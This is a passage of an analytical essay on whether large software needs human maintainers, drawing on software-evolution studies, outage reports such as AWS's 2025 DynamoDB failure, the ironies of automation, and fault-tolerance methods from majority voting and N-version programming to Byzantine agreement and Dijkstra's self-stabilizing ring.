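Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, examined 21 sets of observations from successive releases of OS/360, the operating system whose development Brooks had managed. They proposed that a system in use keeps changing until it becomes cheaper to freeze it and build a new one, and that its structure becomes more disordered unless people do specific work to prevent this.

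In all but three releases, OS/360 grew by no more than about 400 modules, the units that made up its code. One of the three larger releases was so poor that IBM had to follow it with an unplanned clean-up release. The other two ran late and performed disappointingly, and after one of them the system split into at least two separate systems. The limit stayed near 400 throughout, which might suggest that the system was not becoming harder to change, but maintenance costs were rising over the same period. The evidence also comes from only one system, with few data points.

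Lehman eventually proposed eight laws. Four mainly concern the organisation doing the work, such as how steady its pace is. In *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*, Israeli and Feitelson compared all eight with 810 versions of Linux from 1994 to 2008. Their results for the four laws most relevant to rigidity follow.

| Law | What Lehman claimed | What happened in Linux |
|---|---|---|
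| Continuing change | A program becomes less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it | Code for particular processors and devices kept growing with the rest |
| Increasing complexity | Complexity grows unless people work to reduce it | Total complexity grew, but the average per function fell |
| Continuing growth | People must keep adding functions to satisfy users | The number of functions and features clearly grew |
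| Declining quality | Quality appears to decline unless people adapt the program to its surroundings | A combined measure of maintainability improved |

The laws on complexity and quality are hard to refute because both contain the word "unless". If complexity rises, the law on complexity is right, and if it falls, somebody must have worked to reduce it. Israeli and Feitelson found such work in particular places in Linux, but average complexity per function fell mainly because developers added many small functions, which didn't simplify the old ones. The two laws then reduce to the claim that keeping a program easy to change takes effort separate from adding features and fixing faults. Linux is consistent with that claim and suggests that the effort can succeed for at least 14 years.

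Godfrey and Tu found that the Linux kernel grew faster and faster across 96 versions from its first six years. They had expected its growth to slow, because earlier studies had led Lehman and others to expect that a program would grow more slowly as it became larger and harder to work on. More than 60 percent of the kernel's code was device drivers, which translate general requests into instructions for a particular piece of hardware and are mostly independent of each other. A working copy of the kernel included only about 15 to 50 percent of the source files.

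Lemire is right that modularity let Linux grow enormously without stalling, and Hanson is right that most of the growth was content around a small core. The growth figures are weaker evidence of how hard the core was to change, because lines of code measure how much programmers added, not how much effort it took. Israeli and Feitelson also found that the acceleration did not last, and that growth was closer to linear after version 2.5, in the early 2000s.

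Godfrey and Tu also mention Perl, a programming language that had fared less well. Its maintainers had begun a massive redesign because they felt its core had become almost unmaintainable. One of them, Chip Salzenberg, said that newcomers could not make significant changes to the core "without breaking more things than you're adding" until they had learned all its mysteries.

### Fifteen years of a telephone switch

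Eick and colleagues came closer to measuring rigidity itself. The telephone switch had about 100 million lines of source code, and more than 10,000 developers had worked on it over some fifteen years. Its records showed who had changed which lines and when. The researchers defined code as decayed if it was harder to change than it should be, judging by the cost of a change, the time it took and the quality of the result. They then analysed about 27,000 changes to one subsystem.

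In well-organised code, most changes should affect only one place. The chance that a change touched more than one file was below 2 percent in 1989 and above 5 percent in 1996. In 1988 the modules also formed two groups, and programmers who changed a module in one group rarely had to change a module in the other at the same time. The groups had largely merged a year later, and by 1996 they were no longer visible. New functions that the designers had not anticipated may have caused this.

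Some of the increase may reflect growth, since a larger subsystem has more files to touch. Even in 1996, nearly 95 percent of changes affected a single file. Features that spread over more files took more working hours, but this evidence is weaker. The researchers had records of hours for only 54 features, and they called the result suggestive rather than definitive.

The researchers found no dramatic, widespread decay in the switch's software. This didn't surprise them, because the switch was a successful product and people could still add features to it. A study of a failed product might have had quite different results. They had heard only anecdotes about systems that could no longer be changed.

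The second premise is therefore partly right, because software tends to become harder to change unless people work to prevent it. But the evidence from Linux and the telephone switch indicates that the effort required is manageable, and none of these studies documents a well-kept program that became impossible to change.

### When to start again

In practice, "too hard to change" usually means that replacing the program would be cheaper. Suppose changes to an old program cost $10 million a year, and the same changes to a freshly designed one would cost $4 million. A rewrite would save $6 million a year, so it would pay for itself in five years if it cost $30 million, or in six months if it cost $3 million. If programming becomes much cheaper, then, owners can replace software long before it becomes very rigid. The AI-run rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, is an early example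 of AI doing this work.

Owners can also replace a program in pieces. In *Inferring Change Effort from Configuration Management Databases* (1998), Graves and Mockus estimated the effort each change took and suggested using such estimates to find modules that take too much effort to change and might be worth rewriting. They also found that fixing faults was about 80 percent more difficult than adding new functions of similar size. Parnas recommended "amputation" for code modified so often and thoughtlessly that it isn't worth saving.

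A rewrite has to preserve what users rely on, and often nobody has written all of that down. The old code may be the only complete record, and by this stage few people understand it. In one encouraging example, Parnas asked an undergraduate to document a program that no longer worked and whose author had left the country. The student went through each routine systematically, noticed problems, and suggested changes that got the program working again. This was presumably a much smaller job than documenting a telephone switch, but it shows that a careful reader can sometimes recover a design without the author's help.

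In the podcast *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), Hanson still holds that restructuring code only delays the point at which people throw it away. But he adds that old companies decay too, and that society stays healthy because new ones replace them. He suggests that software may need to be replaced in the same way. On this view, a series of programs can keep doing a job even though each one eventually wears out. The maintenance argument then needs the further claim that only people can build the replacements.

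### Systems that learn

Lemire raised the question of ageing because he was interested in artificial minds. He reasoned that if updates damage any software system, an artificial intelligence that wanted to live long might have to limit how much it learned. He saw no reason to expect this, and thought older artificial intelligences would be better at most things than younger ones.

A neural network can have a problem similar to the one Hanson describes, even though training can adjust any of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. In his terms, the weights would be content and the arrangement of layers would be architecture. But the weights depend on each other because later layers use what earlier layers compute. An adjustment that helps with a new task can therefore make the network worse at an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

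A different problem, *loss of plasticity*, is closer to rigidity. After training on a long series of different tasks, a network can become worse at learning the next one than a new network with random weights. For example, some of its units may have stopped responding to any input, so training no longer adjusts them. Resetting a few little-used units from time to time can reduce the problem. Loss of plasticity is a reason to doubt Lemire's confidence, but much of the evidence comes from small networks and artificial series of tasks, so it doesn't show that a much larger system would age in the same way.

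Developers can also discard the weights and train a new network. This removes any rigidity that had built up in the old weights, and developers do not need to understand those weights to do it. A large training run is expensive, but for a system that could pay for one, loss of plasticity would be a recurring expense rather than a reason it would eventually stop working.

Retraining doesn't renew everything, though. The programs that prepare the data and run the training are ordinary software and age in the same way. Other programs and people may also have come to rely on how the old network behaved. A new network that is better on average can still cause problems for some of them, much as switching a program's output from seconds to milliseconds would break programs that expect seconds. And a network that has learned from years of use can be retrained from scratch without losing what it learned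 only if somebody, or the system itself, has kept a record of that experience.

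## Why running systems still need people

The third premise of the maintenance argument is that keeping large software running takes people. Companies do employ *operators*, who watch a system, restart parts of it, add machines and install new versions. But people may do some of this work only because nobody has bothered to automate it. Records of failures help to distinguish that work from work that needs people, because they show where a system's automatic protection was not enough and what people then had to do.

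### Failures in systems built not to fail

Tandem Computers sold machines with built-in spares, so that when one component stopped, another took over. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) examined the failures that customers reported to Tandem over seven months. The reports covered more than 2,000 systems and over 1,300 years of combined running time. There were 166 failures, about one per system every 7.8 years, while conventional systems of the time failed every week or two.

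About a third of the failures came from new products that still had recurring problems. Gray set these aside, along with failures of discs that had no spare, and sorted the other 107 by cause.

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| System administration | 42% |
| – maintenance | 25% |
| – operations | 9% |
| – configuration | 8% |
| Software | 25% |
| Hardware | 18% |
| Environment, such as power cuts | 14% |
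| Unknown | 3% |

(The main categories add up to slightly more than 100 percent because of rounding.)

Gray calculated that about 50,000 hardware faults had occurred and that, because of the spares, fewer than one in 1,000 had interrupted service. People caused more failures than hardware or software did. For example, technicians sometimes unplugged the wrong module, which could disable a working component whose partner had already failed.

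Gray's table attributes 42 percent of failures to people, but it counts only the times when they made things worse. He also estimated that maintenance on running systems improved their availability by a factor of about 100 and caused a failure only once every 52 years. Although he recommended systems that configure themselves and need as little from their operators as possible, removing the technicians would have prevented a quarter of the failures and caused many more.

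The percentages are rough. Gray believed that customers reported only about half of their failures, and that operators were less likely to report the ones they had caused. When a system failed during maintenance, he blamed the maintenance, usually on circumstantial evidence. But the pattern also appeared outside Tandem. Seventeen years later, *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, by Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, found that operator error was the largest single cause of failure in two of the three internet services studied.

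### Why not leave the system alone?

Changes that engineers make to live systems cause roughly 70 percent of outages at Google, according to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the company's book on running large services. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* breaks down the triggers using thousands of postmortems, the reports that engineers write after an outage. Between 2010 and 2017, new versions of programs triggered 37 percent of outages, new settings triggered 31 percent, and hardware triggered only 2 percent.

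A trigger is not always the underlying fault, since a new setting can activate a fault that has been dormant for years. Even so, judging by the figures, an easy way to make a system more reliable might be to stop changing it. If a service has ten outages a year and seven of them follow changes, its owners might expect only three outages in the year after they stop.

Gray similarly recommended installing proven hardware and software and then leaving it alone. But he also cited a Tandem study in which many outages came from known faults with a fix that nobody had yet installed on the failing system. He summarized the two findings as "never change it and change it ASAP!" Most of Tandem's customers waited for the next major release, and the study supported this approach except where a fault was already causing outages.

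The number of remaining outages would probably not stay at three, because the system's surroundings keep changing. Changes in user behaviour, changes by service providers, declining performance and hardware together triggered 21 percent of Google's outages, and all of these can affect a system that nobody has touched. Websites also prove their identity with security certificates that expire on a known date, and if nobody renews a certificate, browsers block the connection. In *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, published on Surfing Complexity, the engineer Lorin Hochstein lists expired certificates among the problems that keep causing outages, including at Google. He adds that a system would eventually stop working properly if people stopped changing it.

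Renewing a certificate is easy to automate, and so is a lot of other routine work. Google hires software engineers as operators so that they will write programs to replace their own manual work, and limits that work to half their time. It aims for a service that basically "runs and repairs itself", though in practice growth and new features keep the engineers busy. An on-call engineer should handle no more than two events on average in a shift of 8 to 12 hours. If there is regularly less than one, Google considers keeping someone on duty a waste of time.

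The number of engineers also grows more slowly than the systems they look after, which is another reason to reject Lanier's forecast that software would turn most people into helpdesk staff. But Google still employs these engineers, even though it has had strong financial reasons to reduce their number and plenty of skilled programmers to do so.

### How Amazon's automation disabled itself

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other organisations. On the night of 19 October 2025, its database service DynamoDB became unreachable in its Northern Virginia region, and many other AWS services that relied on it stopped working. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains what went wrong.

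A program that needs DynamoDB first looks up DynamoDB's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can answer. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and they have to change whenever machines fail or AWS adds new ones. Two kinds of program keep them up to date. The *Planner* monitors the machines and regularly writes a new plan for which ones should receive traffic. The *Enactors* carry out the plans by updating the DNS records. AWS runs three Enactors independently in separate locations, so that updates continue if one stops.

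The outage began with a race condition between two of the Enactors:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, which was true, and began applying it. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. While the slow Enactor worked through its list of addresses, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. A faster Enactor applied one of these newer plans to every address. It then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
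4. At about the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the newer plan with its old one. It had made its check only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan because it was many generations behind. But that plan was now in use, so deleting it removed every numerical address from the record.

From 11:48 pm the phone book still had an entry for DynamoDB, but there was no number in it.

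Normally the next plan would have refilled the entry, but deleting the plan in use had left the system in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply another plan. AWS doesn't describe this state in detail. Presumably the designers had never expected the current plan to be missing. The same condition blocked all three Enactors, so the redundancy didn't help.

Engineers traced the problem to the DNS records in 50 minutes. By 1:15 am they had used temporary measures to reconnect some internal services and repair tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. They restored all the records by 2:25 am.

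Other services still had problems. AWS also rents out virtual computers, and the program that manages the physical machines beneath them must keep renewing a lease on each machine. Many leases had run out while DynamoDB was unreachable. When it came back, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue, so the program made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for fixing this. The engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 am they began limiting new work and restarting selected machines, which emptied the queues. About 75 minutes later, all the leases had been restored.

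Later that morning, an automatic repair system made matters worse. AWS's load balancers, which spread incoming traffic across many machines, use health checks to remove machines that seem to have failed. New machines were entering service before their network settings had reached them, so some healthy equipment repeatedly failed the checks, then passed and went back into service. The switching overloaded the health-check system, and the delays triggered another automatic response that removed more working equipment. At 9:36 am engineers turned that response off, and the connection errors stopped.

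The DNS clean-up had removed what looked like an obsolete plan, and the health checks removed what looked like broken machines. In both cases a program acted on out-of-date or misleading information and did more damage than the problem it was meant to fix. The engineers helped both by making repairs and by stopping other programs from attempting them. Afterwards AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the race condition.

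Hochstein thinks such failures are unavoidable because a system that recovers from more kinds of trouble has to be more complex, and the added complexity creates new ways to fail. An extra program that watched for empty DNS records might have ended this outage in seconds, but on another day it might have changed a correct record. He names two common contributors to major incidents: unexpected behaviour by a subsystem meant to improve reliability, and a person's attempt to fix a smaller problem.

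A single outage can't show which risk is greater. Companies write long reports when automation fails, but not each time a program replaces a broken machine. People could hardly have kept hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date by hand, and they are also slow. The engineers took 157 minutes to restore the DNS records, so a system that failed 100 times a year but recovered by itself within a minute each time would have been down for less time. The outage is good evidence that AWS needed people that night, but not that AWS would be more reliable with less automation.

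### Automation takes the easy work first

Engineers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to people. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the consequences for factories, power plants and aircraft. She wrote that designers may try to eliminate the operator because they consider people unreliable, but still leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate".

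Suppose operators handle 100 problems a year, and engineers then automate 99 of them. The remaining problem is likely to be the strangest, and the operators now face it with far less practice. Bainbridge explained that skills fade without use and that an operator who has not been controlling a process doesn't have a detailed picture of its current state. She worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

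Automated systems are also hard for people to monitor. Studies have found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer keep watching a display on which very little happens. Automation can also hide a developing failure. If a tank starts to leak, for example, an automatic valve may keep opening wider to hold the level steady, so the operator sees nothing unusual until the valve is fully open and the level suddenly drops. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

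This explains why automation can reduce human work without removing the need for people. It doesn't show that the leftover tasks will always need a person, because a designer may later find a way to automate them. Bainbridge expected people to remain because automating some tasks costs more than it is worth and because the public would not accept high-risk systems without people. Neither reason depends on a limit to what machines can do. She thought the response to a failure that develops within seconds had to be automatic. If nobody could make that response reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the plant.

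In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook made the stronger claim that operators continuously create safety. He argued that a complex system always contains several flaws and runs "as a broken system" most of the time. It keeps going because it has spare capacity and because people work around the flaws. They move resources to where they expect demand, protect vulnerable parts and prepare ways to retreat if something goes wrong. Usually they choose a familiar routine, but sometimes they have to invent a new one.

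If Cook is right, failure statistics are badly misleading about operators. Operators might prevent 50 failures a year and cause two, but a table like Gray's would show only the two. Cook gives no count of prevented failures, and one would be hard to make because nobody can be sure that a failure would have happened without the operator. AWS's account fits his description fairly well, since the engineers had to find a remedy that was in no manual. It also fits his warning that every operator action is a gamble, which is why the engineers proceeded so cautiously.

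Cook's observations were about people because people were the only adaptable part of the systems he studied. On his account, the ability to notice that something is wrong and try something different keeps a system safe. Courtney Nash, who co-founded the incident research group VOID, says in Google's *Courtney Nash on Complex Systems* that experts prevent most incidents and end the rest. She concludes that more AI will require more experts. That follows if AI adds complexity and only people can be experts, but whether only people can be experts is the point in dispute.

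Surfing Complexity addresses this more directly. Hochstein says companies keep people on call because situations eventually arise that designers didn't foresee and that conventional automation is too rigid to handle. He notes that AI language models are different, because the same request can produce different responses and some deliberate randomness improves their output. But he doesn't think they are as adaptable as people yet, and he expects people to be on call for the rest of his career. This is an experienced engineer's forecast about a few decades at most, whereas the maintenance argument needs a claim about any future system.

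### Cantrill's hardware faults

In *Intelligence is not Enough*, Bryan Cantrill (2023) tried to say what people contribute that a very intelligent machine would lack. He was responding to the fear that a superintelligent AI could invent weapons and kill everyone. He argued that inventing weapons is engineering, and that engineering takes more than intelligence. To support this, he described several faults that nearly ended Oxide Computer, a company he co-founded that designs its own servers and most of their software.

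One of them involved the main processor of Oxide's new server. The engineers followed the documented steps for switching it on, but it would not start. After 1.25 seconds without activity, it began the power-on sequence again. They suspected the power supply, but it looked good when they measured it, and improving it further changed nothing. Then they connected some of the processor's unused pins, which meant attaching wires to tiny contacts by hand. As expected, this had no effect.

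After several weeks, the engineers traced the problem to the voltage regulator, which supplies the processor with power. The regulator correctly set the voltage the processor requested, but a fault in the regulator's built-in software kept it from sending a message to confirm that it had finished. Without that confirmation, the processor kept restarting, even though its power was fine. The manufacturer's own tool for testing the power did not check for the message. Once the engineers corrected the regulator's software, the processor started.

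In another case, Oxide's network card often failed to connect properly to the processor, until the engineers found that resetting it twice fixed the problem. Older start-up software had long done this, and the card's manufacturer confirmed that its cards had needed the second reset for 19 years. Oxide had written its own start-up software, so its engineers had to discover this themselves.

According to Cantrill, the documentation in these cases was wrong or misleading, and the breakthrough was often something that "shouldn't" have worked. He thought a superintelligent being would never suggest such a thing for that reason. He credited his team's resilience, teamwork, rigour, optimism and curiosity. In a case of corrupted data, for example, the breakthrough came when someone with slightly less expertise noticed that the affected memory addresses looked similar. He said AI can help engineers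 but cannot engineer by itself, because computer programs have no willpower, desire or drive.

The cases show that reasoning alone is not enough. Nobody could have worked out from incorrect documentation that the card needed two resets, so somebody had to try it. But a superintelligent being might still suggest trying it. A good engineer who has watched every documented method fail starts to doubt the documents, and a second reset is easy to try. Cantrill's conclusion depends on a narrow idea of intelligence, in which a clever machine trusts the manual and tries only what ought to work.

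Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the dangers of AI, devoted an episode, *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering* (Shapira, 2025), to the talk. He says he completely disagrees that engineering in the physical world is too complex for AI to do better than human teams. One reply to Cantrill is that a machine might have the qualities he lists, at least in the form that matters for repairs. Persistence in debugging means trying another experiment after the last 20 have failed. Curiosity means following up a number that looks wrong even when nobody has asked about it, and teamwork means combining what several investigators know. A program could do all of these without wanting anything the way a person does.

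Cantrill could answer that nobody will be able to build such a program, but his cases show only that his team had these qualities, not why a program couldn't have them. The reply has a similar weakness, because describing curiosity as a kind of behaviour doesn't show that any machine can behave that way well enough. Tests that give AI systems real incidents to diagnose are better evidence than either argument.

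Cantrill's cases also come from building a new computer rather than running one that already works, so they are a better guide to unfamiliar faults than to everyday maintenance, most of which is more routine. But the engineers at AWS faced unfamiliar faults, and automation tends to leave those to people.

Some of Oxide's work was also physical. When a machine fitted the wrong part to a batch of circuit boards, people had to rework about 1,200 of them in roughly four days. Cantrill often quotes his daughter's remark that AI has no arms or legs. An AI maintainer could identify the wrong part from a photograph but would need a person or a robot to replace it, so the repair required physical labour rather than human programmers.

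He has since become more enthusiastic about AI as a tool. In o11ycast's *Software Is the Killer App for AI with Bryan Cantrill*, he calls it extremely powerful in some domains and says everyone at Oxide should use it enough to learn where it works and where it doesn't. He still sees AI as an assistant to engineers, and recommends asking it to explain a change to an operating system, though "not to have it do it for you". He also expects AI to produce much more software, and compares its maintainers to a fire department in a town where every home is about to get a thousand kitchens. The comparison is a good reason to expect more software failures, but it assumes that people will be the ones fixing them.

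## Fault-tolerant design

The fourth premise of the maintenance argument is that no design method removes the need for people. The oldest reply comes from engineers who build reliable systems out of parts they expect to fail. Extra copies of a part can outvote one that fails, and a system that has gone wrong can return to an earlier state and continue from there. Both techniques work without anyone finding or repairing the underlying fault. If they worked against every kind of fault, a program could keep running indefinitely despite its flaws.

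### Majority voting

Suppose three computers do the same calculation, and a voter accepts any answer that at least two of them give. Each computer is wrong with probability p, whatever the others do. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance that all three are wrong is p³. If wrong computers agree with each other, as they must when the answer is yes or no, the voter accepts a wrong answer with probability

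3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

When p = 0.01, this is about 0.0003, so three computers that each fail once in 100 calculations fail as a group about once in 3,400.

Majority voting among three computers makes a wrong result more likely if p, the chance that each computer is wrong, is above one half. At p = 0.6, the group is wrong 65 percent of the time. If computers that break stay broken, the chance that any given one has broken keeps rising. Once it passes one half, a group of three is more likely to have failed than a single computer. So voting helps a system that has to run for a very long time only if somebody or something replaces the broken parts.

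### When the voters fail too

A real voter can also make mistakes. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) worked out what happens when every component of a circuit sometimes makes an error. His main component was a majority gate, which outputs the value that at least two of its three inputs carry.

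Say that a gate gives the wrong output with probability ε, and that each of its inputs is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. Most of the inputs are then wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, as before. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate errs. Together these have probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If the circuit has three copies of everything, their outputs can feed another round of voting, and then another. This is how the error rate changes from round to round with good gates and with bad ones:

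| Round of voting | Gates that err 1% of the time | Gates that err 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 11.2% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 26.3% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 33.1% |
| Eventually | 1.03% | 50% |

The good gates remove errors from a poor signal, while the bad gates add so many to an almost perfect one that it becomes useless. At an error rate of 50 percent, the output is no better than a coin toss.

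Repeated voting can limit errors only if the gate's own error rate, ε, is below 1/6. Suppose the inputs are only slightly better than a coin toss, with an error rate of 50 percent minus a small amount d. A perfect vote would widen this gap below 50 percent from d to about 1.5d, but the gate's own mistakes multiply the result by 1 − 2ε. The gap therefore grows only if 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) is more than 1, which means ε must be less than 1/6. Below that threshold, the error rate stays bounded however many rounds there are, but it never falls below ε because the last gate can always err.

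Von Neumann called this argument heuristic. The construction he could prove correct needed gates that err less than 0.73 percent of the time, and each extra layer of the circuit roughly tripled the number of gates. A circuit 20 layers deep would need around 3.5 billion gates, so he dismissed the method as impractical. He preferred to carry each signal on a large bundle of wires and add gates solely to restore agreement within the bundle. With enough wires, the designer can make the chance that the whole circuit malfunctions as small as they like.

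Later work on the same problem by the computer scientist Gács (1986) starts from the observation that information stored during a computation decays and "must be actively maintained". This is maintenance in a fairly literal sense, and simple gates can do all of it. That refutes the broadest version of premise four, that nothing made of unreliable parts can keep itself working. But the gates correct only random departures from the circuit's design, so they preserve any mistakes in the design itself.

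### Failures that copies share

Copying a program gives no protection against a fault in the program itself, as the Boeing 787's four generator control units showed. Voting works well for hardware because parts usually wear out at different times, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that design faults in software don't necessarily cause failures at different times.

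One possible remedy is *N-version programming*, in which several programmers each write their own version of a program from the same specification, and the versions vote. The hope is that different people will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted only programs that passed 200 random tests.

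The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million further tests and compared the results with those of an older program that had already been through several million. Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average was about 700 failures. But in 1,255 tests at least two versions failed together, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight versions failed at once.

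The students had not copied from each other, since the shared faults that the researchers first analysed all involved versions from both universities. They had made mistakes on the same parts of the problem. For example, four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong result when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one version.

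Knight and Leveson's counts allow a rough estimate of how much this reduced the value of voting. If three of the 27 versions are picked at random, at least two of them will fail together in about 37 of a million tests on average. If the versions failed independently, the figure would be about one. Voting would still have cut the failure rate to roughly a twentieth of a single version's, which is a worthwhile gain, but an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a system more than 30 times as reliable as the real one.

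Some supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. The result may not generalise far, because the programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. But the student with the most experience of this kind of programming also produced several of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson said only that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

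Even a small proportion of shared failures invalidates the original calculation. Take three computers that each fail with probability 0.01, and suppose a tenth of those failures strike all three at once. The shared failures alone have probability 0.001. The rest have probability 0.009 for each computer, and voting reduces them to about 0.00024. The group therefore fails with probability of about 0.0012, four times the earlier 0.0003. Adding two more computers reduces this to about 0.0010, and no number of extra computers can bring it below 0.001. Once common-cause failures dominate, the only way to make the group more reliable is to find and remove the faults that cause them.

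It is also very hard to show that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability levels that life-critical systems require. For example, if two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that they fail together once in 10 billion hours. A tester running 1,000 pairs of computers would expect to wait more than 1,000 years to observe one such failure.

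For a long time, the main objection to N-version programming was that three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are again experimenting with many implementations of one specification. Versions written by the same model presumably share mistakes, as the students' versions did, so they may improve reliability less than expected.

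Some systems avoid choosing between versions by stopping when the versions disagree. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, and the signals turn red if the programs give different results. On the Airbus A310, disagreement between two programs disconnects the automatic control of the slats and flaps, and the crew can still land safely using backup procedures. This works if the system can stop safely, but then someone has to take over, presumably a person in both of these systems.

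### Machines that send conflicting messages

Voting also requires every machine to count the same votes, but a faulty machine may send different values to different machines. Engineers generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one, until Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that this kind of fault can defeat any traditional three-processor method.

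The same researchers later explained the problem with a story about a Byzantine army, so engineers call such faults *Byzantine*. In Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, and one of the three officers may be a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent conflicting orders. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 really did receive an order to retreat, and he has to obey it for the same reason. One loyal lieutenant then attacks while the other retreats.

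A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, and then follows the majority of the three orders he knows about. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true orders and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are honest, so they have the same three orders and make the same decision.

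In general, it takes 3f + 1 machines to withstand f that behave arbitrarily, so four can cope with one faulty machine and seven with two. Pease and colleagues also showed that 2f + 1 are enough if the machines use digital signatures, which stop a faulty machine from altering another's message unnoticed. In the story, Lieutenant 2 could no longer invent an order to retreat, because he could not forge the commander's signature.

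These guarantees are strong because they hold however the f faulty machines behave. But a single cause can make more than f machines go wrong. If seven machines run the same program and an unusual input triggers a fault in it, all seven can go wrong together, and the guarantee covers only two.

### Restarting

Some failures go away if the system tries again, such as those caused by a stray particle flipping a bit in memory or two operations happening in an unlucky order. The program can recover by going back to a state saved before the failure and continuing from there.

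Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone equipment, builds this idea into the structure of a program. An Erlang program consists of many small processes that share no memory. Some of them, called *supervisors*, start other processes and restart any that crash. A programmer does not have to foresee every error, because a process that encounters one can stop and its supervisor will replace it with a fresh one.

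Restarting works if the cause is gone when the program runs again. It also works, for a time, against a fault that depends on how long the program has been running, such as the one in the 787. It fails when the same input brings the fault back. A program that crashes whenever it reads a certain message will crash again if that message is still first in the queue after the restart. Running three copies doesn't help, since all three read the same message.

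When restarts keep failing, an Erlang supervisor passes the problem to the supervisor above it, which can restart a larger part of the program. That may clear out the data that caused the trouble. If it doesn't, the failure eventually reaches the top and the whole program stops. An alternative is to discard the message that caused the failure, but someone has to judge whether it is safe to lose. The saved state must also be undamaged, because restoring a save made after unnoticed damage brings the damage back.

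### A ring that corrects itself

A supervisor has to detect failures. In *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1974) showed that some systems can recover even if none of their parts can detect a fault. He called a system *self-stabilizing* if it reaches a legitimate state after a finite number of moves, whatever state it starts in and whatever order its parts act in. Every possible move from a legitimate state must also lead to a legitimate state.

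One of his examples is a ring of machines that take turns doing something only one may do at a time, such as using a shared printer. In a ring of four machines, numbered 0 to 3, each machine stores a number from 0 to 3 and can read only its own number and its left-hand neighbour's. Machine 0's left-hand neighbour is machine 3.

- Machine 0 has a turn if its number is the same as its neighbour's. It ends its turn by adding 1 to its number, or going back to 0 if the number was 3.
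- Any other machine has a turn if its number differs from its neighbour's. It ends its turn by copying the neighbour's number.

The right to take a turn is called a token, and a legitimate state has exactly one. Here the ring starts in a wrong state with three tokens:

| Numbers in machines 0, 1, 2, 3 | Machines with a token | Machine that moves next |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |
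| 0, 2, 1, 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

After two moves only one token is left, and from then on it travels round the ring. Dijkstra left the proof to the reader, but the idea is short. Only machine 0 can bring in a new number, because the others just copy. There are four numbers, and the other three machines can hold at most three of them, so as machine 0 counts up, it must eventually hold a number that no other machine has. It then can't move again until machine 3 has the same number, which can happen only after machines 1, 2 and 3 have copied it in turn. All four numbers are then equal, and machine 0 has the only token.

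This kind of self-repair needs no diagnosis and covers states the designer never thought about. The AWS programs that failed in October 2025 lacked this property, because once the current plan was missing they could not apply another. Dijkstra's guarantee still allows several machines to use the printer at once until the ring settles. Somebody also has to define in advance which states are legitimate, which is easy for a printer and much harder for a superintelligent program. Most importantly, the ring can repair its numbers but cannot correct the rules its machines follow. If a fault in machine 2's program stops it from ever copying, the token will get stuck there permanently.

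### Restarts during AI training

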